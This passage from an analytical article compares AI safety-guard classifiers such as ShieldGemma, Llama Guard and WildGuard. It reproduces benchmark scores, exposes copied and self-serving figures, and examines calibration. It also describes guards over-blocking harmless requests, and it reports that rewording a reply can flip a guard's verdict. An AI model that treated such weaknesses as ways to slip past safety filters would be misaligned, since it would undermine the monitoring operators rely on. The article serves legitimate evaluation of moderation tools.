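GuardReasoner, one of the 14 guards in the Domyn test, is trained to reason before it gives a verdict, but Harsh and colleagues used a simplified prompt that asks for a one-word answer. GuardReasoner came tenth by recall, and it is unknown how it would have done with its reasoning on.

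They also dropped any answer that they couldn't read as a verdict. GuardReasoner's recall on HarmBench, 0.9898, matches 97 catches out of 98 items, but the set has 103. Its recall on StrongREJECT, 0.9860, matches 141 out of 143, but the set has 154. An operator has to either block or allow every message. If the operator allowed the messages with unreadable answers, GuardReasoner's recall would be 0.94 on HarmBench and 0.92 on StrongREJECT. Both sets are small, so the effect on its overall rank depends on how many answers were unreadable in the larger sets.

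The biggest change in the Domyn ranking comes from Qwen3Guard, whose verdict can be safe, unsafe or controversial. Harsh and colleagues reported its results both with "controversial" counted as safe and with it counted as unsafe.

| Qwen3Guard 4B | "Controversial" counts as safe | "Controversial" counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 46.75% | 83.97% |
| Precision | 89.12% | 68.79% |
| F1 | 61.33% | 75.63% |
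| Rank by recall, of 14 | 10th | 1st |
| Rank by F1, of 14 | 8th | 2nd |

They argue that the third verdict should count as unsafe because a live system has to either block or allow each message, and because these items are harmful in context. Readers can estimate from the published figures how many items got each verdict and how many of those the test labeled harmful.

| Qwen3Guard's verdict | Items | Share harmful |
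|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | about 22,800 | 89% |
| Controversial | about 30,200 | 53% |
| Safe | about 26,400 | 26% |

The "controversial" verdict works as a grade between safe and unsafe. Items that received it were twice as likely to be harmful as items judged safe, but only about as likely as an item picked at random from the whole test set, where 55% are harmful. Counting them as unsafe is like lowering the threshold for an unsafe verdict.

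Harsh and colleagues could also have given ShieldGemma a looser setting, since it produces a probability and a tester can flag everything above 0.2 instead of 0.5, but they used its yes-or-no answer. With only its "unsafe" verdicts counted, Qwen3Guard is slightly better than ShieldGemma 2B on both kinds of error, but the ten places between them in the published ranking come mostly from the looser setting that only Qwen3Guard got.

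## Whether others reproduce the developers' scores

Google's ranking and the later ones use different datasets, thresholds and harm policies, so they can conflict even if every published score is correct. A narrower check is to run a model on the data its developer used and see whether it gets the same score. Two papers report scores that allow this check. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares 22 other models with a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 other models with LLaDA-Guard, which tests whether the label "safe" or "unsafe" better predicts the words of a text.

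Both groups were presenting a new guard model of their own, so weak results for the others were in their interest. One of Lek's co-authors also works at IBM Research, and IBM makes Granite Guardian, one of the models in that comparison.

### The same models on the same datasets

In the table below, Google reports the optimal F1. Liu and colleagues and WildGuard's developers calculate F1 from the models' verdicts, while Lek and colleagues flag every text with a probability above 0.5. Meta's scores for Llama Guard 3 in Microsoft's catalogue come from other test sets, so the Llama Guard rows show only whether the two later groups agree.

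| Model | Dataset | F1, developer | F1, Liu and colleagues | F1, Lek and colleagues | AU-PRC, developer | AU-PRC, Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | ToxicChat | 0.704 | 0.069 | 0.170 | 0.778 | 0.597 |
| | OpenAI Moderation | 0.812 | 0.139 | 0.162 | 0.887 | 0.613 |
| | WildGuardTest | – | 0.094 | – | – | – |
| ShieldGemma 9B | ToxicChat | 0.694 | 0.679 | 0.683 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
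| | OpenAI Moderation | 0.821 | 0.786 | 0.789 | 0.907 | 0.887 |
| | WildGuardTest | – | 0.577 | – | – | – |
| ShieldGemma 27B | ToxicChat | 0.729 | – | 0.302 | 0.811 | 0.637 |
| | OpenAI Moderation | 0.805 | – | 0.509 | 0.886 | 0.691 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | ToxicChat | – | 0.531 | 0.540 | – | 0.579 |
| | OpenAI Moderation | – | 0.797 | 0.791 | – | 0.873 |
| | WildGuardTest | – | 0.762 | – | – | – |
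| Llama Guard 4 12B | ToxicChat | – | – | 0.512 | – | 0.560 |
| | OpenAI Moderation | – | – | 0.737 | – | 0.794 |
| WildGuard 7B | ToxicChat | 0.708 | 0.708 (copied) | 0.706 | – | 0.838 |
| | OpenAI Moderation | 0.721 | 0.721 (copied) | 0.726 | – | 0.852 |
| | WildGuardTest | 0.889 | 0.889 (copied) | – | – | – |

Two groups roughly reproduced Google's scores for ShieldGemma 9B. Their F1 scores were one to two points lower on ToxicChat and three to four points lower on OpenAI Moderation. Small shortfalls are expected because Google reported F1 at the best threshold, which can't be lower than F1 at the fixed threshold the groups used. AU-PRC, which needs no threshold, was two points higher than Google's on one dataset and two points lower on the other. Lek and colleagues also treated the OpenAI texts as prompts, whereas Google entered them as chatbot replies.

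Independent tests also reproduce WildGuard's scores to within half a point. The two later groups' scores for Llama Guard 3 agree to within a point on both datasets.

### Google's headline claim, run again

Lek and colleagues calculated an AU-PRC for WildGuard, which Google had not done, so their results allow a direct comparison on Google's main measure. The table gives the average over the two outside datasets Google used, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation.

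| Model | AU-PRC, Google's table | AU-PRC, re-run | F1, Google's table | F1, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.845 | 0.844 | 0.758 | 0.736 |
| WildGuard 7B | – | 0.845 | 0.715 | 0.716 |
| Llama Guard 1 | 0.737 | – | 0.687 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | – | 0.726 | – | 0.666 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | – | 0.677 | – | 0.624 |

ShieldGemma still scores higher than Llama Guard, even newer versions. Its AU-PRC is 11.7 points higher than Llama Guard 3's and 16.6 points higher than Llama Guard 4's, although the lead over Llama Guard 3 comes almost entirely from ToxicChat. On OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma 9B had the highest AU-PRC of all 13 models, including LLaDA-Guard.

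Google reported that ShieldGemma beat WildGuard by 4.3 points of F1. The gap falls to 2.0 points when both models use a fixed threshold, and their AU-PRC is equal.

The order reverses on the other four datasets in Lek and colleagues' comparison, which were the XSTest prompts and three sets of chatbot replies. On these, ShieldGemma 9B averaged an AU-PRC of 0.893, Llama Guard 3 averaged 0.947 and WildGuard 0.969. Google's scores on its two datasets are sound, so for the 9B model, much of the conflict between Google and later testers is about which datasets to use.

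Scores on SafeRLHF, one of the reply sets, differ widely between tests. The dataset contains pairs of replies to the same question, and Lek and colleagues say they kept only questions with one safe and one unsafe reply, as WildGuard's developers had done. Yet Lek and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.924 for WildGuard, against 0.642 in its developers' test, and 0.886 for Llama Guard 3, against 0.444 in the test by Liu and colleagues. They used a sample of 1,000 pairs, but sampling can't explain gaps of 28 and 44 points. The tests probably used different data or labels under the same name.

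### The 2B and 27B models

The other two sizes of ShieldGemma fall far short of Google's figures. Part of the reason is the threshold. If a guard's best possible F1 on a dataset is $f$, the precision ceiling used earlier to check Google's figures for the OpenAI API implies

$$\text{AU-PRC} \le f + \frac{f^2}{2}\ln\left(\frac{2}{f} - 1\right)$$

Given its AU-PRC of 0.597 on ToxicChat, the 2B model must reach an F1 of at least 0.47 at some threshold, but it scored only 0.17 at a threshold of 0.5. On OpenAI Moderation, its best F1 must be at least 0.48, but it scored 0.16. A lower threshold would have raised F1 by about 30 points on each dataset.

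The threshold doesn't explain the rest of the gap. The 2B model's AU-PRC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is 18 points below Google's figure on ToxicChat and 27 below on OpenAI Moderation, so in this run the model also ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones much less reliably. It did better on replies, with an AU-PRC of 0.909 on SafeRLHF, compared with 0.884 for the 9B model, and both models reached 0.868 on BeaverTails. But the 2B model's F1 was only 0.26 on SafeRLHF and 0.25 on BeaverTails, because it scored most harmful replies below 0.5.

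Liu and colleagues got even lower scores for the 2B model. It had an F1 of 0.058 on SimpleSafetyTests, which means it caught three of the 100 prompts, all of which are harmful. The 9B model caught 85. On HarmBench's 239 prompts, the 2B model had an F1 of 0.118, which means it caught 15.

Other testers got the 2B model to work. Harsh and colleagues measured its recall on HarmBench at 81.6%. They had removed some items, but that is unlikely to explain the difference between 82% and 6%. On GuardBench, the 2B model nearly matched the 9B model on English prompts.

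The most likely explanation is the setup, which neither group describes fully. Lek and colleagues used each model's official template and recommended settings, but they don't say which of ShieldGemma's harm definitions they entered or how they combined the answers. Liu and colleagues say only that they used the original code. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a paper on another rival guard model, reports using the set of definitions in Google's paper as ShieldGemma's policy.

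The near-zero scores are therefore poor evidence of how well the 2B model performs when an operator follows Google's method. Operators still face a practical risk, because two research groups used published code or templates and ended up with a filter that let most harmful prompts through.

Only Lek and colleagues re-ran the 27B model. Its AU-PRC was 17 to 20 points below the score Google reported, and over their six datasets it averaged 16 points less than the 9B model. Google had found the three sizes nearly equal, so a fault in this run seems more likely than a real gap, but one run isn't enough to be sure.

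### Scores that pass from paper to paper

Liu and colleagues write that they used the other models' original code to replicate the results, but they evidently copied WildGuard's scores. All 13 have a zero in the second decimal place (70.80 and 88.90, for example), which would almost never happen by chance. Rao and colleagues, who developed WildGuard, had published their scores to one decimal place. The scores for ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 rarely end in zero, so those look like new runs.

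Rao and colleagues tested guards on replies to XSTest questions in two ways, once for spotting harmful replies and once for spotting refusals. Liu and colleagues' table lists the earlier scores for harmful replies as refusal scores, an error which shows that they copied them.

| F1 on XSTest replies | Harmful replies, Rao and colleagues | Refusals, Rao and colleagues | Refusals, Liu and colleagues |
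|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 0.820 | 0.629 | 0.820 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.908 | 0.641 | 0.908 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 0.528 | 0.442 | 0.528 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 0.604 | 0.485 | 0.604 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.466 | 0.586 | 0.466 |
| WildGuard | 0.947 | 0.928 | 0.947 |

Their refusal test has 499 replies and their harm test has 446, so actually running both tests couldn't have produced the same six scores on each. The mistake helped most of the rivals, so it wasn't self-serving.

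Four papers give the OpenAI API a low F1 on ToxicChat, all based on one measurement. WildGuard's developers, Rao and colleagues, reported 0.254 in June 2024. The score was probably that low because of a badly placed threshold. Google printed the same figure a month later, and Liu and colleagues in *GuardReasoner* and Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) in *GuardReasoner-VL* printed it as 25.40. The *GuardReasoner-VL* table also gives the API two scores on data with images, which WildGuard's developers never tested, so the API's row may combine two versions of OpenAI's service.

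*GuardReasoner-VL*, which covers images as well as text, also repeats *GuardReasoner*'s text scores for ShieldGemma 2B and 9B to the second decimal. But its scores for the group's own earlier models differ slightly from those in *GuardReasoner*, at 79.43 against 78.79 for the largest on ToxicChat. The near-zero scores for ShieldGemma 2B in the two papers are therefore a single result.

Copying scores is defensible when the paper discloses it. In another comparison, Liu and colleagues state that they took the scores for the R2-Guard model from its own paper. Lek's re-run shows that the copied WildGuard scores on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation were accurate.

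Copied scores become misleading when the two papers use different measures. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard with 0.3 billion parameters, reports macro-averaged F1 and describes this as WildGuard's protocol, while Rao and colleagues reported F1 for the harmful class alone. If GLiGuard's average is over the harmful and harmless classes, the two measures can differ widely on HarmBench, which has no harmless prompts. A guard that catches 234 of its 239 prompts has a harmful-class F1 of 0.989 but a macro F1 of 0.495, because the harmless class scores zero.

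### Training data related to the test

WildGuard has an advantage on WildGuardTest because most of its training data was generated by the same process as the test. It is also linked to the Aegis test, because its training data includes about 9,500 prompts that people wrote for older safety datasets, among them the training half of Aegis, which NVIDIA used to train its own Aegis Guard. WildGuard's developers also had GPT-4 write harmless training prompts modelled on ten patterns from XSTest, and WildGuard got its best F1 scores in Lek's test on the two XSTest sets. These links don't show that WildGuard saw the test questions themselves.

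The table compares scores on these sets with scores from elsewhere. The scores for WildGuard and Aegis Guard are copied. Aegis Guard is the defensive version, which flags text that NVIDIA labels as needing caution.

| F1 on prompts | WildGuard | Aegis Guard | Llama Guard 3 8B | ShieldGemma 9B | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 0.889 | 0.785 | 0.762 | 0.577 | 0.63 |
| Aegis | 0.894 | 0.848 | 0.714 | 0.776 | 0.79 |
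| ToxicChat | 0.708 | 0.700 | 0.531 | 0.679 | 0.23 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.721 | 0.675 | 0.797 | 0.786 | 0.47 |
| HarmBench | 0.989 | 0.777 | 0.989 | 0.680 | 1.00 |

WildGuard ranks first on WildGuardTest and seventh on OpenAI Moderation among the nine open guards from Meta, NVIDIA, Google and the Allen Institute in this comparison. The drop isn't a reliable measure of how much WildGuard gains from being tested on its developers' own benchmark, because it can't apply OpenAI's definitions and the two sets have different proportions of each class.

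WildGuard leads Llama Guard 3 by 13 points on its own test, WildGuardTest, and by 18 on ToxicChat, so its strength isn't limited to its own test. A bias toward WildGuard wouldn't explain ShieldGemma's weakness on WildGuardTest either. Llama Guard 3, which has no known link to the test, beats ShieldGemma 9B on it by 18 points, and ShieldGemma's score is lower than a guard would get by flagging everything.

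Among test sets that include harmless prompts, Aegis Guard gets its highest score on the one that shares its name. That score is only six points above what flagging every prompt would get, and WildGuard scores nearly five points higher on the same set.

GuardReasoner has the most overlap between training and test data. Liu and colleagues trained it on the training parts of WildGuard's data, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, then tested it on prompts from three of the four. Those three sets make up 71% of their weighted average for prompts. The largest GuardReasoner model leads WildGuard by 3.1 points in that average, and its eight-point lead on ToxicChat accounts for all of the difference. Among the sets it wasn't trained on, it is level with WildGuard on OpenAI Moderation and SimpleSafetyTests and seven points behind on HarmBench.

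Lek and colleagues handled this better. They trained LLaDA-Guard on WildGuard's data and a later version of Aegis, and left both out of their main comparison.

### How much the testers' own interests matter

Developers of a new guard have little reason to investigate a rival's suspiciously low score. Lek and colleagues report that ShieldGemma 27B does far worse than the 9B version, and Liu and colleagues report that the 2B version catches 3 of 100 severe requests. Neither group explains its result. Correcting these scores wouldn't have changed either group's main claims, because their closest competitors were other models, so deliberate sabotage is unlikely.

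Some of Liu and colleagues' other choices clearly favour their model, GuardReasoner. They report that it beats Llama Guard 3 by 20.84 points on average, but a third of that average comes from detecting refusals, a task for which Llama Guard has no output. Without that task, the lead is about 14 points.

GuardReasoner's developers revised the test labels by having three people relabel the items their model had got wrong, with its explanation in view. With only two possible labels, each change turns one of GuardReasoner's errors into a correct answer, so its score can only rise. On OpenAI Moderation, the largest GuardReasoner model rose from 0.720 to 0.834, while Llama Guard 3 fell from 0.797 to 0.777 and lost its lead. Some of the original labels may well have been wrong, but a fair correction would also have covered the items that other guards got wrong.

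Lek and colleagues report several results unfavorable to LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard beats it by 1.4 points on AU-PRC, and LLaDA-Guard leads WildGuard by less than 0.1 points on F1.

The 9B scores are the most credible. Google wanted a high score for ShieldGemma and the later groups had no reason to give it one, yet their results were within four points of each other. The same holds for WildGuard's F1 on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, where Lek's re-run matches the developers' figures. ShieldGemma's 2B and 27B scores lack such agreement, and a tester with no guard model to promote would have to run both sizes with Google's exact instructions to find out whose scores are right.

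## Whether the models' confidence can be trusted

ShieldGemma, Llama Guard and WildGuard can each provide a probability that a message is harmful. Operators can use this probability to choose a threshold and to pick out uncertain messages for human review. Both uses depend on calibration, which is how closely a guard's scores match how often it is right.

If a guard's scores are calibrated, an operator can work out a threshold without labelled data. Suppose a miss is λ times as bad as a false alarm, as in the formula used earlier. For a message with probability p of being harmful, the expected loss is λp if it is let through and 1 − p if it is blocked, so blocking is better when p is above 1/(1 + λ). The writing tool, with λ at 2, should flag everything scored above 0.33, and the clinical tool, with λ at 10, everything above 0.09. But if one in five of the messages scored at 0.05 is actually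 harmful, the clinical tool will let them all through, with an expected loss of 2 each instead of the 0.8 from blocking them.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Confidence here means the probability that the guard gives to its own verdict, so a harm score of 0.95 is a confidence of 0.95 in "unsafe", and a harm score of 0.05 is a confidence of 0.95 in "safe". The tester sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that are right, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

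$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

N is the number of items, M the number of bins and |B_m| the number of items in bin m. Suppose a guard gives 80 verdicts with a confidence of 0.95, of which 75% are right, and 20 with a confidence of 0.60, of which 55% are right. Then

$$\text{ECE} = 0.8 \times |0.75 - 0.95| + 0.2 \times |0.55 - 0.60| = 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17$$

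This guard is overconfident in both bins. An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin, even if the accuracy is low.

### Nine guards on twelve datasets

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine open guard models, none of them their own, on twelve public datasets. (This is a different Liu from the lead developer of GuardReasoner.) The table gives each model's average ECE in percent. A further column, calculated from their figures, gives the average without HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, the two prompt sets that contain only harmful items.

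| Mean ECE, % | Prompts, all seven sets | Prompts, five sets with harmless items | Replies, four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 18.1 | 18.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 16.1 | 19.2 | 24.0 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 22.0 | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 22.7 | 19.7 | 26.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 20.7 | 23.2 |
| Llama Guard 1 | 28.5 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| MD-Judge v0.1 | – | – | 11.4 |
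| HarmBench classifier, Mistral | – | – | 17.8 |
| HarmBench classifier, Llama 2 | – | – | 28.0 |

WildGuard has the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts and the first Llama Guard the highest, but most of that gap comes from the two test sets that contain only harmful prompts. A guard that flagged everything with full confidence would have an ECE of 0 on those sets, so guards that flag readily score better on them. On the other five sets, WildGuard and the first Llama Guard are less than two points apart, and the permissive Aegis Guard has the lowest average.

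Liu and colleagues conclude that guards tend to be overconfident. On WildGuardTest prompts, WildGuard and the first and third versions of Llama Guard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. The Llama Guards' errors were mostly harmful prompts labeled "safe", so much of their misplaced confidence was in that verdict.

Overconfidence can't account for all of the reported calibration error, though. If a guard is overconfident in every bin, its ECE can't exceed its error rate, because confidence never goes above 100%. On ToxicChat, WildGuard's F1 of 0.708 means that at most 10.5% of its verdicts were wrong, yet Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 19.8%. Either WildGuard was underconfident in many correct verdicts, or the calculation differed from the published formula. Lek and colleagues later measured an ECE of 8.0% for the same guard and dataset. Their figures for Llama Guard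 3 are also lower on every dataset both groups tested, so the ECE values in the table are less certain than the general finding that these guards are miscalibrated.

Calibration also varied with the source of the text. On a HarmBench set of disguised requests, ECE averaged 50.8% for prompts across the six guards that handle them, and 20.3% for replies across all nine guards. WildGuard's ECE on replies ranged from 9.2% for those written by the chatbot Qwen to 37.3% for those written by Koala. Each chatbot contributed only 33 to 69 replies, which the testers spread over 15 bins, and ECE tends to come out too high on small samples. Still, a shift that large would matter to an operator who replaces the chatbot but keeps the guard's old threshold.

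Liu and colleagues left out ShieldGemma because it judges one policy per run, which doesn't match the mixed policies of public datasets. Google's rule of taking the highest score gets around this, but that score tends to understate the overall risk even if each separate score is perfectly calibrated, because the chance of breaking at least one rule is never lower than the chance of breaking any particular rule. For example, if ShieldGemma scores a message at 0.30 for each of four harms, the overall score is 0.30. If the harms were independent and each score were right, the chance that the message broke at least one rule would be 76%. Real harms overlap, so the true gap is smaller.

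### Correcting the scores afterwards

The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of the verdict, log(p/(1 − p)), by a number T that the tester fits on labelled examples. With T above 1, every score moves towards one half. In the worked example above, a T of 2.68 lowers the 0.95 confidence to 0.75 and the 0.60 to 0.54, and ECE falls from 0.17 to about 0.002. The guard still gets the same 29 of 100 verdicts wrong.

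Like the temperature in Google's formula for ShieldGemma's score, T changes no verdict at a threshold of 0.5, because a score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, and zero divided by T is still zero. T also keeps the scores in the same order, so AU-PRC stays the same. Verdicts can change at other thresholds. With T at 2, a harm score of 0.05 becomes 0.19, so the clinical tool, with its threshold of 0.09, would now flag the message. The operator could have got the same result by lowering the threshold on the original scores. Temperature scaling makes a threshold easier to choose but doesn't improve the trade-off between misses and false alarms.

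Liu and colleagues fitted one temperature per guard on XSTest and applied it to the other datasets. On replies, this scaling reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) of eight of the nine guards by between half a point and just over three points. The ninth, MD-Judge, was already the best calibrated and got worse. On prompts, scaling made little difference except for the first Llama Guard, which improved by about two points.

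The temperature worked better when fitted on data similar to the test set. Fitting it on 100 examples from WildGuard's training set cut Llama Guard 3's expected calibration error (ECE) on WildGuardTest prompts from 20.5% to 16.4%, while the temperature fitted on XSTest left it at 20.4%. On replies, the WildGuard temperature cut the ECE from 11.1% to 8.6%, while the XSTest temperature raised it to 13.0%. An operator who wants calibrated scores therefore needs some labelled messages from the traffic the guard will see.

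Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. The tester gives the guard a prompt with no content, such as a single space, and treats any lean towards "safe" or "unsafe" as bias. Each verdict's probability is then divided by its probability on the blank prompt. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank prompt a 0.905 probability of being safe and 0.095 of being unsafe. For a message with a harm score of 0.20, the corrected scores are 0.20/0.095 = 2.1 for unsafe and 0.80/0.905 = 0.9 for safe, so the verdict changes from safe to unsafe.

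Unlike temperature scaling, this method moves the threshold. On the original scale, the new threshold equals the harm score of the blank prompt. The table gives each guard's new threshold and its ECE on prompts before and after the correction.

| Guard | Harm score of a blank prompt | Mean ECE, all seven sets, % | Mean ECE, five sets with harmless items, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.005 | 14.4 → 24.1 | 18.1 → 33.7 |
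| Llama Guard 2 | 0.011 | 22.9 → 20.0 | 20.7 → 22.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 16.1 → 15.4 | 19.2 → 19.9 |
| Llama Guard 1 | 0.245 | 28.5 → 25.8 | 19.7 → 17.8 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 0.469 | 22.0 → 21.8 | 15.5 → 15.7 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 0.706 | 22.7 → 21.7 | 19.7 → 15.2 |

Liu and colleagues describe contextual calibration as the better method for prompts, except for WildGuard. Their averages support this, but for Llama Guard 2 and 3 the whole gain comes from the two test sets that contain only harmful prompts, where a lower threshold can only help. For WildGuard, the method corrected a bias that wasn't there. The model correctly rated a blank prompt harmless with near certainty, and the correction cut its threshold to 0.005 as a result. On replies, contextual calibration raised the average ECE of seven of the nine guards, and MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 33.3%.

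### Tests that include ShieldGemma

Hu, of the Illinois Institute of Technology, tested ShieldGemma in *Safety-Flag*, a preprint of July 2026. The test used about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of seven benchmarks: BeaverTails, XSTest, WildGuard, Aegis, ToxiGen (statements about social groups), Ethics (descriptions of moral and immoral acts) and ToxiChat (Reddit-based dialogues, unrelated to the ToxicChat that Google used). Six general-purpose models and four guards classified the same items. None of the guards was Hu's own. The guard comparison leaves out Ethics because guards aren't built to judge morality in general.

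| | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.131 | 0.092 | 0.069 |
| Aegis Guard 7B | 0.167 | 0.187 | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.345 | 0.048 | 0.155 | 0.094 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.502 | 0.038 | 0.178 | 0.174 |
| General-purpose models, mean | 0.182 | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.140 |

All four guards are better calibrated than the average general-purpose model. WildGuard and Aegis Guard were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks named after them, but in the cases where Hu found no documented overlap, the guards still had a lower expected calibration error, averaging about 0.13 compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models.

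ShieldGemma has the highest expected calibration error (ECE) of the four guards, but the gap to Llama Guard 3 is only about the size of the margin of error that Hu gives for the general models. Its miss rate is a bigger concern, since it let through half of the harmful items. Hu links this to a policy that covers only four kinds of harm and notes that ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful items from BeaverTails. ShieldGemma might catch more with all six of Google's definitions.

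The last column, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), measures how well a model's confidence helps to find its errors. The tester sorts the verdicts from most to least confident, calculates the error rate on the most confident 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and averages the results. Lower is better. If confidence had no relation to correctness, AURC would roughly equal the overall error rate. ShieldGemma got about 27% of verdicts wrong and has an AURC of 0.174, so sorting by confidence cuts the average error by about a third. The cut is about half for Llama Guard 3 and Aegis Guard, and a little over 40% for WildGuard. ShieldGemma made the most errors, and its confidence was the least useful for finding them.

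Hu tested human review on the six general-purpose models. When people took over the half of the items with the least confident verdicts, the average error rate on the other half was 15%, compared with 26% for all items. The reduction ranged from 7 to 14 percentage points.

Lek and colleagues also measured ShieldGemma's calibration, on seven datasets. The 9B model's average ECE was 0.119, against 0.095 for Llama Guard 3, 0.109 for WildGuard and 0.127 for Llama Guard 4. Their own LLaDA-Guard had the lowest, at 0.088. In both tests, ShieldGemma 9B's ECE was about 0.024 higher than Llama Guard 3's, but its gap to WildGuard differed widely between the two. ShieldGemma's 2B and 27B versions did worse, at 0.198 and 0.161, but the runs for those two sizes look faulty.

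The 9B model was better calibrated on prompts than on replies, a difference its average doesn't show. On ToxicChat, its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.025 was the lowest of all 13 models. On SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, two sets of chatbot replies, its ECE was about 0.21, compared with 0.06 and 0.13 for WildGuard.

ShieldGemma did better on a second measure in the same test, negative log-likelihood, which penalises an error more heavily the more confident it is. For a harmful message, a harm score of 0.2 adds a penalty of 1.6, and a score of 0.01 adds 4.6. ShieldGemma 9B averaged 0.40, better than Llama Guard 3 (0.47), WildGuard (0.48) and Llama Guard 4 (1.69). So although ShieldGemma's confidence was further from its accuracy on average, it seems to have made fewer errors with near-total confidence.

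ShieldGemma also had a lower error than Llama Guard 3 on a different task. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave guards the first 5 to 20 tokens of a chatbot's reply and compared their scores with the share of 16 continuations that turned out unsafe. They report that their own guard's average squared error was 81% lower than ShieldGemma's and 91% lower than Llama Guard 3's, so ShieldGemma's error was about half of Llama Guard 3's. Neither ShieldGemma nor Llama Guard 3 was built to judge the start of a reply, so this is weak evidence about ordinary use.

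### Good calibration with many misses

A guard can be well calibrated and still miss half of the harmful messages. Suppose it judges 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages and uses only two scores:

| Harm score | Messages | Harmful | Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 50 | 46 | Unsafe |
| 0.36 | 150 | 54 | Safe |

Both scores are exactly right, since 46 of 50 is 92% and 54 of 150 is 36%, so ECE is 0. The guard still misses 54 of the 100 harmful messages and raises 4 false alarms, much like ShieldGemma in *Safety-Flag*. An operator can see from the scores that the "safe" verdicts are doubtful, but can't use them to separate the 54 harmful messages from the 96 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to catch the harmful ones would flag everything.

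A low ECE is even easier to reach when harmful prompts are rare. In ToxicChat, 87% of prompts are harmless, so a guard that called every prompt safe with a confidence of 0.87 would have an ECE of 0 without catching anything. ShieldGemma 27B came close to this in the test by Lek and colleagues. Its ECE on ToxicChat was 0.042, about half of WildGuard's 0.080, but its F1 was 0.30, compared with 0.71 for WildGuard.

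Hu found the same pattern among the general-purpose models. OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute, had the lowest ECE of the five ranked models, 0.127, but the highest miss rate, 54.1%. Calculating ECE separately for harmful and harmless items shows that OLMo-2 was much worse calibrated on the harmful ones (0.310) than on the harmless ones (0.063). Llama 3.1, which flagged 85% of harmless items, had the opposite result, with an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones.

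Temperature scaling can't fix either model, because it changes a model's confidence but not its verdicts. Hu fitted temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0 to the six general models, which cut their expected calibration error (ECE) to between about a third and a sixth of the original. At a temperature of 9, Llama 3.1's confidence of 0.99 in a verdict drops to 0.62, but it still flags the same 85% of harmless items.

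Calibration on a balanced test also doesn't carry over to real traffic, even if the guard scores each kind of message the same way. When half of the messages are harmful, a calibrated score of 0.9 is nine times as common among harmful messages as among harmless ones. If only 7% are harmful, about 40% of messages with that score will be harmful. An operator who knows the share of harmful messages can correct for this, but many don't know it.

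### Scores that change with the wording

Confidence scores are also unreliable if they change when a message is reworded. In one example from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), a guard model rates the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" as 98% safe but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" as 41% safe, so the second counts as unsafe at the usual threshold.

The two researchers, at the chip company Qualcomm, had a language model paraphrase replies and then counted how often at least one paraphrase changed the verdict. This happened for 39% of the replies that ShieldGemma 9B had rated at least 75% likely to be unsafe. The figure was 50% for Llama Guard 3 8B and 60% for IBM's Granite Guardian 8B. For replies they had rated at least 75% likely to be safe, it was below 1% for all three guards.

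A confident "unsafe" verdict appears much less stable than a confident "safe" one, but the evidence is weak. The unsafe group probably contained few replies, since its results are round figures such as 50% and 60%. The same 4-billion-parameter model wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning, so some verdicts may have changed because the meaning did.

Pinneri and Louizos then retrained the guards to give all paraphrases of a reply a similar score. The retrained guards changed their verdicts less often, and ECE fell by up to 40%, although they hadn't been trained for calibration. ShieldGemma 9B's flip rate, averaged over confident and doubtful verdicts, fell from 29.8% to 15.7%. Its accuracy on BeaverTails rose only from 47.7% to 49.1%, still below the roughly 57% it would score by flagging every reply.

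## Harmless requests that get blocked

A guard model over-blocks when it flags harmless content, most often content that only sounds dangerous. The two questions in each of these invented pairs share a frightening word.

| Shared word | Harmless question | Harmful question |
|---|---|---|
| Blow up | How do I blow up a photo to poster size? | How do I blow up a post office? |
| Poison | Which houseplants could poison my cat? | How do I poison my neighbour's cat? |
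| Steal | How do I steal second base in softball? | How do I steal a car without the key? |

XSTest, the best-known test of over-blocking, has 250 harmless prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful ones for contrast, according to Artificial Analysis. Over-blocking also affects people who write about themselves. In one of Hu's examples, a writer calls coming out to their parents the hardest and most freeing thing they have ever done. Two general-purpose models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, flagged the sentence as unsafe.

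### Why an XSTest F1 is not a false-alarm rate

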